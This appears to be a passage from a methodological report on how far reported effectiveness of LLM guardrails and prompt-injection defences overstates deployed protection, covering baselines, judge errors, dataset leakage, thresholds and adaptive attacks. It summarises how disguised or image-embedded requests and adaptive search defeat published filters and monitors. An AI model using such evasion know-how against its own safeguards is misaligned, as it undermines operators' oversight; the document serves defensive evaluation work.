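A discount may also have to correct for how results reach the public. The best-documented comparison comes from research on nudges in behavioural economics. A nudge is a small change in how people receive a choice, such as a reminder letter or a simpler form, that leaves the options and incentives essentially unchanged. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared nudges in academic journals with 126 randomised trials by two US organisations that run nudges for government. The average nudge raised the share of people who took the desired action by 8.7 percentage points in the journals and by 1.4 points in the government trials.

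Even in this comparison, the size of the discount depends on how the effect is measured. In percentage points, the effect in government was 84 percent smaller than in the journals. Relative to the share of people who acted without a nudge, the gains were 33.4 percent in the journals and 8.0 percent in government, which makes the discount 76 percent.

The two organisations had kept records of all their trials, including the disappointing ones, which let the researchers estimate the effect of selective publication. In the working paper of the same title, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) report that the median group receiving a nudge had 484 people in the journal trials and 10,006 in the government trials. A typical journal trial could reliably detect only effects of at least 6.3 points, compared with 0.8 points for a government trial. A small trial of a weak nudge would therefore usually find nothing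 statistically significant unless chance exaggerated the effect. The researchers estimated that trials with no significant result had about a one in ten chance of publication, although that estimate was uncertain.

The working paper concluded that selective publication could account for the whole difference. The published version attributes about 70 percent of it to selective publication and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. For example, the journal studies more often involved in-person contact, while the government teams relied more on letters and emails. The government trials did not repeat the journal studies, so the comparison cannot show how much any particular nudge lost at scale. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) uses 123 earlier trials and several large trials of vaccination prompts to look for systematic reasons why nudges work better in some settings than in others.

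Selective reporting could inflate scores for defences in much the same way. Suppose ten vendors each have a filter that really detects 80 percent of one kind of attack, and each tests it on 100 such attacks. By luck alone, the best of the ten will score about 86 percent on average. If each vendor uses 10,000 attacks, the best score will average less than 81 percent. A buyer who sees only the best score needs to discount it by about six points in the first case and less than one in the second, although the filters are identical. This discount depends on the size of the test and the number of results that stayed private.

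Unlike photographs or reminder letters, attackers can adapt to defeat what researchers are testing. They can examine a filter, revise a failed message and try again, whereas rerunning the classifiers would not have changed the ImageNet results. Attackers may also put more effort into a widely used filter than an obscure one, in which case two products with the same score would need different discounts.

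### What a reduction could be a constant of

It is still uncertain what form the discount should take for defences, as Meta SecAlign, the injection-resistant model from the email contest, shows. More than 95 percent of attacks on it failed in earlier benchmarks, but 68 percent failed in the contest. That is a relative cut of 28 to 32 percent, close to the top of the planning rule's range, while the odds of an attack failing fell by a factor of at least nine. In this one case, the planning rule's relative cut would have predicted the drop much better than the equivalent cut in odds.

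A constant reduction makes sense if it describes one particular change between a test and a deployment, and if its form matches that change. A route that bypasses the filter can justify a constant relative cut, because it removes the same share of every filter's protection. If attacks have become harder to stop, the reduction can be a fixed shift in odds or on the probit scale. A correction for selective reporting can be the same for tests of similar size, competition and secrecy.

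These effects can occur together, and even when they are the same for every filter, the total percentage reduction can differ. Suppose that harder attacks in deployment divide every filter's odds of catching them by 2.4, and that a tenth of all attacks arrive by a route nobody screens. A filter that caught 85 percent of attacks in testing would then catch 63 percent, a relative cut of 26 percent, while one that caught 99 percent would catch 88 percent, a cut of 11 percent.

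## How much of a reported figure is due to the defence itself?

Sometimes part of the protection reported in a test doesn't come from the defence, but a discount for deployment assumes that all of it does. If a vendor credits a filter with stopping attacks that would have failed anyway, part of any later "drop" in its effectiveness is protection that the filter never provided.

### The undefended baseline

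The undefended baseline is the attack success rate of the same system without the defence. If that rate is 3 percent, a filter that does nothing will appear to stop 97 percent of attacks.

Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, tested a defence that alters a model's internal activity while it reads a tool's output, to make it less likely to treat that output as instructions. He replayed on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, the 2,052 attack attempts that had fully succeeded in the LLMail-Inject email contest. None succeeded with the defence and only 128 did without it, so the undefended model already resisted 94 percent of them.

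The zero is therefore less informative than it looks, because the other 1,924 attempts could not show whether the defence worked. For attacks that do work on the undefended model, zero successes in 128 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3 percent. Treating the result as zero in 2,052 would suggest a rate of at most 0.2 percent.

Some of the model's resistance came from another defence, the contest's own prompts, which warned it not to follow instructions in emails. When Russinovich removed those warnings, the success rate of attacks on the undefended model rose from 7 to 25 percent in a sample of 256 attempts. Testers who call a system undefended should say which protections they left in place.

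Even when the attacker adapts, most of a defence's reported score can come from attacks that would have failed without it. AutoDojo, a program that rewrites its prompt injections after each attempt, failed 63 percent of the time against Llama-3.1-8B with the PromptGuard-2 filter and 62 percent without it.

When a filter's score comes from the model it protects, the score can fall if the operator changes the model. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, put WildGuard, a guardrail that reads only text, in front of two models that accept images. When the harmful requests were inside images, WildGuard blocked none of them. With WildGuard in place, 93 of 100 attacks failed on InternVL3 and 41 of 100 on Pixtral, compared with 92 and 40 without it. An operator who tested WildGuard with InternVL3 and deployed it with Pixtral would see its apparent effectiveness fall by more than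 half.

To measure what a defence adds, testers need a control arm, which runs the same attacks on the same model with the same settings and scoring but without the defence. Both arms should also include harmless requests, because a system can stop every attack by refusing every request. On Google's Gemini models, the configuration with the best safety score in one comparison by Zhang and colleagues refused 74 to 100 percent of harmless requests.

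Russinovich also compared CounterSteer with a placebo. CounterSteer shifts the model's activity in a particular direction, and the placebo shifted it by the same amount in a random direction. On one set of 141 attacks, 2.6 percent succeeded with the real direction and 19.1 percent with a random one. This suggests that the direction matters as well as the disturbance to the model's activity, but he tried too few random directions for an exact test to reach statistical significance.

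### The guardrail's share of the refusals

A control arm measures the total effect of adding a defence. Zhang and colleagues also worked out which part of the system produced each refusal. When a guardrail like WildGuard blocks a request, it replaces the model's answer with a fixed message. The researchers counted the responses that exactly matched this message and used a language model to identify the tested model's own refusals. The guardrail's share of refusals is the number of its blocks divided by the number of all refusals.

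Each test used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, either placed in images or disguised in text as programming tasks or logic problems. In different versions of the disguised-text tests, WildGuard received either the disguised text, as it would in real use, or the original request, which no deployed filter would have.

| What WildGuard received | WildGuard's blocks | Model's own refusals | WildGuard's share |
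|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder text, with the request in an image | 0 | 36–91 | 0% |
| The disguised request | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

The guardrail and the models were the same in all three settings, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a results table would usually describe the settings identically. They repeated the tests with disguised requests and got almost the same counts.

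What WildGuard received also changed the measured protection. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model and disguise | No guardrail | WildGuard given the disguised request | WildGuard given the original request |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, programming | 57% | 48% | 1% |
| InternVL3, logic | 39% | 25% | 1% |
| Pixtral, programming | 60% | 44% | 1% |
| Pixtral, logic | 51% | 31% | 1% |

WildGuard appears to cut attack success by 97 to 98 percent when it is given the original request, but it cuts attack success by only 16 to 39 percent when it is given the text an attacker would actually send. The smallest of these latter reductions is not statistically significant. A buyer who applied the planning rule to the higher figures would expect a cut of about 68 to 84 percent, which is far too optimistic even if the attackers and the model stay the same as in the test.

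The measured effect of ECSO also depended on whether its internal prompts contained the original request or the disguised one. ECSO asks the model to check its own answer and, if the answer seems harmful, to write another from a caption of the attached image. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it seemed to lower attack success by 63 points when the prompts contained the original request. With the disguised request, the reduction was 3 points, or 11 in a repeat, and neither result was statistically significant.

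The researchers supplied the original request to one step of ECSO at a time. It made no significant difference to the harm check, where they had expected it to help. It mattered in the step that writes the new answer, because the model then answered the plain request instead of the disguised one. ECSO's score therefore came partly from using a different input from the one in the attack.

This error does not affect every defence. SemanticSmooth, which paraphrases a request before the model answers it, reduced the programming disguise's success rate on InternVL3 from 57 percent to 2 or 3 percent, whichever text its internal check received. It is unclear how often the error occurs in published work. Zhang and colleagues examined the code of four other test systems and a popular benchmark, and found several places where a tester could easily supply the wrong text, but they did not find a published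 figure from those systems that the error had inflated.

The guardrail's share is also a poor measure of how much harm the guardrail prevented. When the requests were in plain text, WildGuard blocked all 100 on both models, so its share was 100 percent each time. Only a comparison with the control arm shows that WildGuard lowered attack success from 45 percent to zero on Pixtral, but just from 5 percent to zero on InternVL3, which would have resisted nearly all the attacks anyway.

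### Effects smaller than the noise

Even with a control arm, two runs can differ for reasons unrelated to the defence. Bounite and Iklassov (2026) studied this in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, using 400 cases from Agent Security Bench, each of which gives an agent two ordinary tools and one planted by an attacker. They ran seven open-weight models on servers configured to give the same output for the same input, and repeating a run exactly changed no verdicts.

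The order in which the benchmark listed the tools depended on a random number that Python draws at startup. Changing this number reversed up to 17 percent of a model's verdicts, but the attack success rate moved by at most 5 percentage points because changes in opposite directions cancelled out.

Listing the tools in a fixed order makes the results repeatable but can bias them. All the attackers' tools had capitalised names, so sorting the list alphabetically put them first. On Llama-3.1-8B, 193 of 400 attacks succeeded with the sorted list and 118 with the list reversed.

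Bounite and Iklassov propose a cautious test of whether a defence deserves credit for a result. They rerun each arm with a different random seed and add the two arms' shares of changed verdicts to get a noise margin. They credit the defence only if its effect is larger than this margin in both pairs of runs.

This test was applied to the sandwich defence, which repeats the user's task after every tool result. On Llama-3.1-8B, the defence lowered attack success by 4.5 points with one random seed and 1.8 points with another. Changing the seed altered 59 verdicts without the defence and 44 with it, so the margin was (59 + 44) / 400, or 25.8 points, far larger than either reduction. An operator who measured 4.5 points and then 1.8 might conclude that the defence had lost 60 percent of its effect, although only the seed had changed.

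The sandwich defence had a small effect. The margin counts every changed verdict against the defence, which is the worst case, so it can't detect small improvements. The researchers therefore drew eight new sets of random tool orders and ran each set with and without the defence, keeping the order for each case the same. Attack success was lower with the defence all eight times, by an average of 4.8 points. If the defence did nothing, eight differences in the same direction would occur by chance 2 times in 256, or 0.8 percent of the time. Correcting for testing two models doubles this to 1.6 percent. On the other model, Qwen3.5-9B, they found no clear effect.

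Attacks on undefended Llama-3.1-8B succeeded about 38 percent of the time on average in earlier runs, so the sandwich defence stops roughly one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise work. The benefit is modest, and it took sixteen runs to establish.

Software failures can also look like protection. In four runs, the server rejected all 400 requests, and the benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0 percent because it had no category for cases that never ran. Attacks can also be counted as stopped when the agent has stopped working. Adding a warning to the user's task reduced attack success on Mistral-Nemo-12B by about 26 points, but in 69 percent of the attacks the warning stopped, the agent had not used any tools. Some of the protection was real, since attack success also fell from 33 to 12 percent when the agent still acted.

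### Errors by the automated judge

Testers can often tell from an agent's actions whether an attack worked. For jailbreaks they have to assess a piece of text, and they commonly use another language model as a judge. The judge's sensitivity is the share of successful attacks that it counts as successful, and its specificity is the share of failed attacks that it counts as failed. The observed success rate combines the real successes it finds with the failures it miscounts:

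observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge with 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity labels 15 percent of attacks as successful. The true rate is then (0.15 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 11.8 percent. In 1,000 attacks, about 118 would really succeed, and the judge would correctly label 106 of them. It would also label 44 of the 882 failures as successes, for a total of 150.

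Judge errors can understate a defence's protection as well as exaggerate it. If the same judge reports a 60 percent attack success rate without the defence, the corrected rate is 64.7 percent. The defence then cuts attack success by 82 percent, rather than the 75 percent calculated from the uncorrected rates. A defence can also look more effective than it is if it makes the model's answers vaguer and the judge misses more of the harmful ones. Testers should therefore have people label a sample of answers produced with the defence and a sample produced without it, and estimate the judge's error rates separately for each.

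Those estimates need to be accurate, especially when few attacks succeed. If the judge's specificity in the example is 90 percent rather than 95, the corrected success rate falls from 11.8 to 6.3 percent.

The formula also works only if people agree on what counts as a success. Zhang and colleagues had four judges score the same stored answers, and the attack success rates differed by a factor of two to four. The judges disagreed about whether to count answers that reconstructed the structure of a harmful program without its harmful content, and no correction can settle that question. Attack success fell under all four judges in the comparisons of ECSO, so a comparison between two arms scored by the same judge is more trustworthy than either arm's rate. Comparing rates from papers that used different judges is much riskier.

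Russinovich tried using a language model to judge whether answers were correct, but rejected it. In one sample it accepted 12 of 24 answers, while an exact comparison accepted only one, and it sometimes gave different verdicts on identical answers. He instead measured attack success with fixed rules that check the agent's tool calls. An audit found that even these rules had missed 13 of the 117 successful attacks in a replay on the undefended Qwen3-30B model.

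### Choosing the best version

Developers usually try many versions of a defence and keep the one that scores best. Part of its lead may be luck, which a larger test would reduce. But it may also score well because it suits the wording of the attacks used to develop it, and testing it on more attacks with the same wording would not remove that advantage.

Russinovich measured a case of this while developing CounterSteer. For gpt-oss-20b, he tried at least 16 directions, 16 strengths and 20 combinations or other variants. One alternative did better than the version he eventually kept in every comparison on the development attacks. For example, among attacks in which text on a web page tries to change a detail of an action the user wants, 6.3 percent succeeded against the alternative and 12.6 percent against the version he kept. He then tested both versions once on attacks he had set aside.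 This time 16.7 percent succeeded against the alternative and 4.2 percent against the version he kept.

This final comparison used only 24 attacks of that class, of which four succeeded against the challenger and one against the version Russinovich kept. That is too few to show that the challenger was worse, although it also did worse on two other sets of attacks. The kept version's 4.2 percent was probably lucky, because 13.5 percent of attacks succeeded against it in a separate test on 52 attacks of the same class, which is close to its development score. The results do show that the challenger's lead was not reliable. A developer who had published the challenger's development score would have claimed that it stopped 94 percent of these attacks, but it stopped 83 percent in the new test.

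Setting attacks aside for testing works only if they differ from the ones used in development. After his tests, Russinovich discovered that 12 of the 52 attacks he had set aside differed from a development template only in capitalisation or a single space. He found no sign that these 12 had improved the results, but they could not test how the defence would handle unfamiliar wording.

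## How far does detection fall on unfamiliar inputs and at stricter thresholds?

Test attacks can resemble the development set without sharing any wording with it, because both came from the same source. A detector may therefore do much better in its test than on inputs from elsewhere, even if no attacker has adapted to it. Detection can fall further when the operator raises the threshold to reduce false alarms.

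### How a classifier learns to recognise a dataset

Developers usually train a guardrail on a mix of public attack collections and public collections of harmless text. The attacks might come from a contest and the harmless text from an old archive of company email. Texts from the two sources also differ in length, layout, subject and date. Training reinforces any feature that predicts the right label, so the guardrail may learn to tell contest entries from company emails, which is often easier than telling attacks from ordinary messages.

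*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) studied this problem with 18 datasets containing about 105,000 examples, 47 percent of them attacks. One dataset, Mosscap, collects attempts to extract a password from a chatbot. Every Mosscap example in the benchmark is an attack and includes the same instructions to keep a password secret, so a classifier could label them all correctly by recognising the instructions alone. Once deployed, that classifier might flag innocent questions to an assistant with similar instructions and miss attacks on an assistant with different ones.

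Fomin started with 18 datasets and merged two similar ones, leaving 17. Six contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text, so for these eleven, recognising the dataset was enough to know the label. He also trained a separate classifier to identify which of the original 18 datasets an example came from, and it was right 96.6 percent of the time, compared with 5.6 percent for guessing.

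### Leaving out a whole dataset

Developers usually test a classifier on examples they have set aside at random. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the data into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. Each part contains examples from nearly every dataset, so a classifier that has learned to recognise examples from the Mosscap dataset will be tested on more of them and get them right. The official test split of a public dataset has the same weakness if the classifier trained on the rest of that dataset.

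Fomin compared these ordinary tests with tests on datasets left out of training. He trained a detector on all the datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The detectors were simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity as it processed each input.

The detector built on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. In 1,000 random pairs of an attack and a harmless input, it would therefore score the harmless input higher about 4 times in the first test and 88 times in the second. AUC fell by a similar amount on Gemma-3-27B and by about twice as much on two smaller Qwen models. Fomin reports drops of 8.0 to 16.5 points across the four models, although the rounded scores for the smallest model differ by 16.9.

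The lower AUC combines scores from 17 classifiers. These scores may not share a scale, so part of the fall could come from combining them. Accuracy at a fixed threshold avoids this problem. Fomin reports this accuracy for six datasets with an official test split, although the two accuracy columns below use different samples from each dataset.

| Dataset | Share of attacks | Accuracy, same source in training | Accuracy, dataset left out | Relative cut |
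|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 27% |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 19% |
| Enron emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 17% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 3% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1% |

Four of the six cuts fall between 15 and 30 percent, which is the best support so far for the planning rule's range. However, only one of those four, the Mosscap figure, is a cut in a detection rate. On Mosscap, the detector went from missing 5 attacks in 1,000 to missing 206, so a discount that divides the odds by about three would have been far too small. The Enron dataset contains no attacks, so the lower accuracy there means the detector flagged 17.4 percent of harmless emails, up from 0.8 percent. The other two cuts mix missed attacks with false alarms.

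Detection also varied widely across the collections that contained only attacks. When each collection was left out of training, the Llama detector caught 43 percent of the attacks in HarmBench, 71 percent of those from the LLMail-Inject email contest and 99 percent of those in InjecAgent, which hides instructions in the results of an agent's tools. The detector built on the smallest Qwen model caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. An operator could not have predicted these differences from cross-validation, where AUC was above 0.99 for every model.

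It is less clear why performance fell. Fomin found that one version of the detector used 14 features whose value depended on having a particular dataset in training. Removing all 14 lowered AUC by only 0.001, perhaps because other features compensated, and Fomin does not claim that they caused the drop. A simpler explanation may be that the remaining datasets contained nothing like the attacks left out of training. When Fomin left out both collections of openly harmful requests at once, instead of one at a time, detection of those requests fell from 71 to 45 percent.

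Developers do not yet have an easy remedy. Fomin tried seven standard techniques meant to make a classifier depend less on the source or balance of its training data, and they changed average accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Testing a classifier on datasets left out of its training gives only a rough estimate of its performance in deployment. If the datasets resemble each other, the test will be too easy, and if they look nothing like real traffic, the result could be too high or too low.

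### New prompts for existing guardrails

A buyer usually can't retrain a finished guardrail with a dataset left out, and may not know which datasets the vendor used. If the training data included the benchmark itself, which researchers call contamination, a high score could partly reflect memorised examples.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten openly available guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0 percent, but scored 33.8 percent on the new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 fell by only 6.5 points, from 56.2 to 49.7 percent. Young suggests that training data contamination may explain the large drops, and recommends judging guardrails mainly by how well they generalise.

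The falls in accuracy are hard to compare because the two sets had very different proportions of harmful and harmless prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A guardrail that let every prompt through would detect nothing in either set, but its accuracy would still drop by almost 32 points, from 38 percent on the public prompts to 7 percent on the new ones.

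Young also published each guardrail's accuracy on all the harmful prompts together, so detection can be estimated separately for the two sets. The estimates below are ranges because it isn't known how many of the ten harmless new prompts each guardrail classified correctly. They assume a total of 1,445 prompts, which fits the published accuracies, although the sources Young lists add up to 100 more.

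| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Estimated detection, public | Estimated detection, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard's drop remains after this correction. Its detection rate fell by at least 60 percent in relative terms, twice the largest cut in the planning rule. But Llama Guard 3's 26-point drop in accuracy mostly or entirely disappears, because it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. Granite Guardian caught about half in both sets. It also wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless prompts, so its stable detection rate would be of little use to a buyer.

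Contamination may explain part of Qwen3Guard's drop, but the two sets differ in too many ways to tell how much. Young wrote the new prompts in styles he expected to work, such as harmful requests presented as research or corporate security work. Many of the public prompts were openly harmful or used well-known jailbreaks. Even a guardrail that had seen neither set might do worse on the new one. A fairer test of contamination would use new prompts in the same styles as the public ones.

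Young accepts that the results do not prove contamination. He gives a margin of error of about 8 points for the new set, too small to explain Qwen3Guard's drop but large enough to make the ranking of some guardrails uncertain.

### Checking for copied examples

Developers can check their own training data directly for overlap with test sets. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin did this in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) for a small guardrail they had trained on Russian and English. At least 27.1 percent of their Russian prompt injection test set overlapped with the training data, as did 21.3 percent of the prompts in Aegis-2.0, a public English safety benchmark. The overlap was lower in two other public collections, at 10.0 percent for S-Eval's attacks and 3.2 percent for ToxicChat.

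The overlap probably made little difference to the Russian score. The guardrail missed 4 of the 4,417 attacks. Even if all four were among the roughly 3,220 attacks with no known overlap, it would still have caught 99.9 percent of that group.

But a test set can resemble a guardrail's training data even if it contains no copied text. HiveTraceGuard-Pro caught 88 percent of the English versions of the same 4,417 attacks, while another guardrail, YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B, caught about 90 percent in each language. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's training data favoured Russian, and its developers assembled the Russian test set themselves, so the Russian test may have suited it in ways that a search for overlapping text cannot detect.

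### Defences outside their original tests

A defence can also encounter unfamiliar documents and attack goals. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published defences on two existing prompt injection benchmarks, Open-Prompt-Injection and SEP, and on 13 new task sets, which included question answering, summarisation and code completion. The injected instructions were for things a real attacker might want, such as phishing links, advertisements and false messages about an expired subscription, whereas those in older benchmarks are often trivial and unrelated to the document.

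Attacks on the undefended model succeeded 44 percent of the time on Open-Prompt-Injection, 72 percent on SEP and 56 percent on the new tasks. The table shows how much each defence reduced these rates. Its figures for the new tasks are for injected instructions with no added tricks.

| Defence | Open-Prompt-Injection | SEP | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISanitizer | 91% | 96% | 80% |
| PIGuard | 100% | 100% | 52% |
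| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 46% |
| DataFilter | 84% | 99% | 34% |

PISanitizer, which removes suspected instructions from the text, kept most of its effect. PIGuard and PromptGuard, which detect injections, stopped every attack on the older benchmarks but lost about half of their effect on the new tasks. An average reduction of 15 to 30 percent would have been too large for PISanitizer on one comparison and much too small for the other three defences.

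Results also varied widely around the average for the new tasks. On questions about short passages from SQuAD, PIGuard lowered attack success from 86 to 15 percent. On summaries of long government reports, PIGuard lowered it only from 85 to 80 percent, and PromptGuard did not lower it at all. The attackers' goals were the same in both tasks, but the injected text is a much smaller part of the input in a long report. A company that tested PIGuard on short passages and deployed it on long reports would lose nearly all the protection it expected.

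Some defences kept blocking attacks but also prevented the assistant from doing useful work. Attention Tracker let almost no attacks through on the new tasks, but it reduced the assistant's average task score from 74 to 15 percent even when there was no attack.

### Why operators tighten the threshold

Unfamiliar harmless inputs cause false alarms, as the Enron emails did. Oblakov and colleagues found another example in Russian requests typed with the wrong keyboard layout, a common mistake for people who switch between alphabets. Their guardrail flagged 1.6 percent of ordinary harmless requests and 26.2 percent of harmless requests typed in the wrong layout.

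False alarms are a larger problem when attacks are rare. If only 10 of 100,000 requests are attacks, a filter with a detection rate of 85 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent catches 8.5 of them on average and flags about 1,000 harmless requests, so only about one alarm in 119 is real. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0085 percent for half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate.

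Most public tests are too small to measure a rate that low. In a test with 2,000 harmless inputs, a single false alarm gives a rate of 0.05 percent. Even a test of 10,000 harmless inputs would produce only about one false alarm at the required rate, too few for a reliable estimate.

A false-positive rate of 1 percent might be acceptable if the operator sends the thousand flagged requests to a slower, more accurate model or asks users to confirm risky actions. If the filter blocks requests automatically, it wrongly blocks a thousand for every eight or nine attacks it stops, which is a strong reason to raise the threshold.

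### How much detection a stricter threshold costs

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, measured how far detection falls at stricter thresholds on familiar and unfamiliar prompts. They trained several detectors on 694 prompts from three public datasets, then tested them on 149 other prompts from the same datasets and on three unfamiliar datasets of 678 to 3,986 prompts each. The table gives detection rates for one of the strongest detectors, a fine-tuned DeBERTa language model, at three false-positive rates. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

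| Test prompts | 10% false positives | 5% false positives | 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same datasets as training | 97% | 94% | 74% |
| New harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 59% | 52% | 34% |
| New injections and harmless prompts with suspicious wording | 64% | 60% | 35% |
| Qualifire, a larger set of injections and harmless prompts | 45% | 29% | 10% |

Lowering the false-positive rate from 10 to 5 percent reduced the detector's detections by only 3 percent on familiar prompts, but by 35 percent on Qualifire. An operator who relied on the familiar prompts would greatly underestimate how many detections a stricter threshold loses on unfamiliar ones. If 10 of 100,000 requests like those in Qualifire were attacks, the detector would catch 4 or 5 of them at a 10 percent false-positive rate, with about 10,000 false alarms. At a 1 percent rate, it would catch one, with about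 1,000 false alarms.

Some of these figures are rough. The familiar test had only 40 harmless prompts, so one false alarm would be a 2.5 percent rate, and the 74 percent figure applies only when no false alarms are allowed. On the set with suspicious wording, results varied greatly between training runs. Akinrele and Gowda also chose each threshold using the test data, which favours the detectors.

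The detection rate of a detector trained on only 694 prompts may also fall further on unfamiliar inputs than a commercial detector's would. The researchers therefore tested the prompt injection scanner from LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf toolkit, without training it further. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, the scanner caught 33 percent of the attacks in Qualifire, somewhat more than DeBERTa did. On the set with suspicious wording, it caught 0.3 percent because too many harmless prompts scored as high as the attacks. More training data therefore helped with at most one kind of unfamiliar input.

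Fomin trained his detectors on a far larger collection, but their detection rates also fell a lot when he tightened the threshold. The table gives the rates for the Llama-3.1-8B detector, each measured on a dataset left out of training.

| Type of attack | 4.4% false positives | 0.4% false positives | Relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful requests | 67.0% | 45.8% | 32% |
| Jailbreaks | 62.7% | 20.4% | 67% |
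| Injections in outside content | 64.9% | 20.5% | 68% |
| Injections in tool results | 94.5% | 24.3% | 74% |
| Password extraction | 63.4% | 11.5% | 82% |

At the looser threshold, the detector did best on injections in tool results, but at the stricter one it missed three quarters of them. Such a large loss is not inevitable, since at the same false-positive rate of 0.4 percent, Meta's PromptGuard 2 caught 37 percent of injections in outside content and 49 percent of jailbreaks, roughly twice as many as Fomin's detector. However, Fomin could not leave any dataset out of PromptGuard 2's training, which may have included some of the attacks.

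A language model prompted to act as a judge is harder to adjust, because it usually gives a verdict without a score. The operator has to reword the prompt and test the result. Fomin tried four wordings with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge. Detection of injections in outside content and tool results ranged from 11 percent with 1.4 percent false positives to 93 percent with 18.9 percent false positives. The wording that detected 93 percent also flagged 91 percent of the harmless emails in one dataset, so an operator who chose it for its detection rate would have had to turn it off.

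## How far does protection fall when attackers adapt and persist?

In all those tests, the attacks did not change in response to the filter. When attackers adapt and persist, protection falls because the attacks improve and because there are more of them. Published studies often measure both effects together.

### Trying, observing and revising

In an adaptive attack, the attacker repeatedly makes an attempt, observes what the system does, and uses the result to write a better one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways to do this. People can revise attacks by hand, or a language model can rewrite the most promising attempts so far. Reinforcement learning trains the attacking model on its own successes and failures. Gradient methods use the target model's internal workings to calculate which words to change, so they need access to the model itself.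 The researchers found these methods unreliable on text.

The attacker may get a lot of feedback or very little. Someone attacking the email assistant might learn only that the private information never arrived. An attacker who can also see the filter's score for each message can tell whether a new wording is closer to the threshold, even if the filter still blocks it.

A static score is a poor guide to how a defence will do against an attacker who adapts, because it measures the share of old attacks that fail rather than how hard it is to find one that works. If a filter stops 99 of 100 test messages, the attack success rate is 1 percent, but an attacker who finds the one message that worked can keep using it and write variations on it. Even a filter that stops all 100 may be relying on some feature they share, such as a commanding tone, which the attacker can drop.

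### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues, most of whom work at AI companies, attacked 12 published defences. The original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

| Type of defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Markers or extra instructions tell the model what to follow | Spotlighting and the sandwich defence, above 95%; RPO, 96–98% |
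| Training | Developers train the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers and StruQ, 100%; Meta SecAlign, 96% |
| Filtering | A separate classifier looks for attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, 90% or more; PIGuard, 71% |
| Secret knowledge | A hidden check tests whether outside text has taken over the model | Data Sentinel, every case tested; MELON, 76–95% |

MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. The search program beat MELON 76 percent of the time on one model with no information about this check, and 95 percent of the time when given a description of the defence.

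The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and the participants beat all 40 challenges. In each of the 29 scenarios that people and the search program both attempted, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69 percent of them. Much of the human lead came from the number of people trying. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the program.

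Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank the defences. They followed each defence's original evaluation where they could, so the benchmarks and models differ, and they chose whichever attack they thought most likely to work. PIGuard's 71 percent therefore doesn't show that it is the best of the twelve. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro completed, from 74 percent without a defence to 39 percent.

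Some of these defences also lost less protection than the contrast between "near zero" and "above 90 percent" suggests, because they had provided little to begin with. The researchers tested eight of them on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools to carry out simulated tasks. Without a defence, the benchmark's static attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro 30 percent of the time, and the search program succeeded 100 percent of the time. The table shows how much six of the defences reduced those rates.

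| Defence | Success, static attack | Success, adaptive search | Reduction, static attack | Reduction, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 7% | 1% |
| Sandwich defence | 21% | 95% | 30% | 5% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 13% | 6% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 7% | 10% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 100% | 11% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 100% | 29% |

MELON and PIGuard stopped every static attack but lost 89 and 71 percent of their effect, respectively, against the search program, far more than the planning rule allows. The other four defences had little effect even on the static attack. On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never worked, with or without a defence, so a vendor could have reported an attack success rate of zero for any of these products. The search program succeeded against the undefended model in 75 percent of scenarios.

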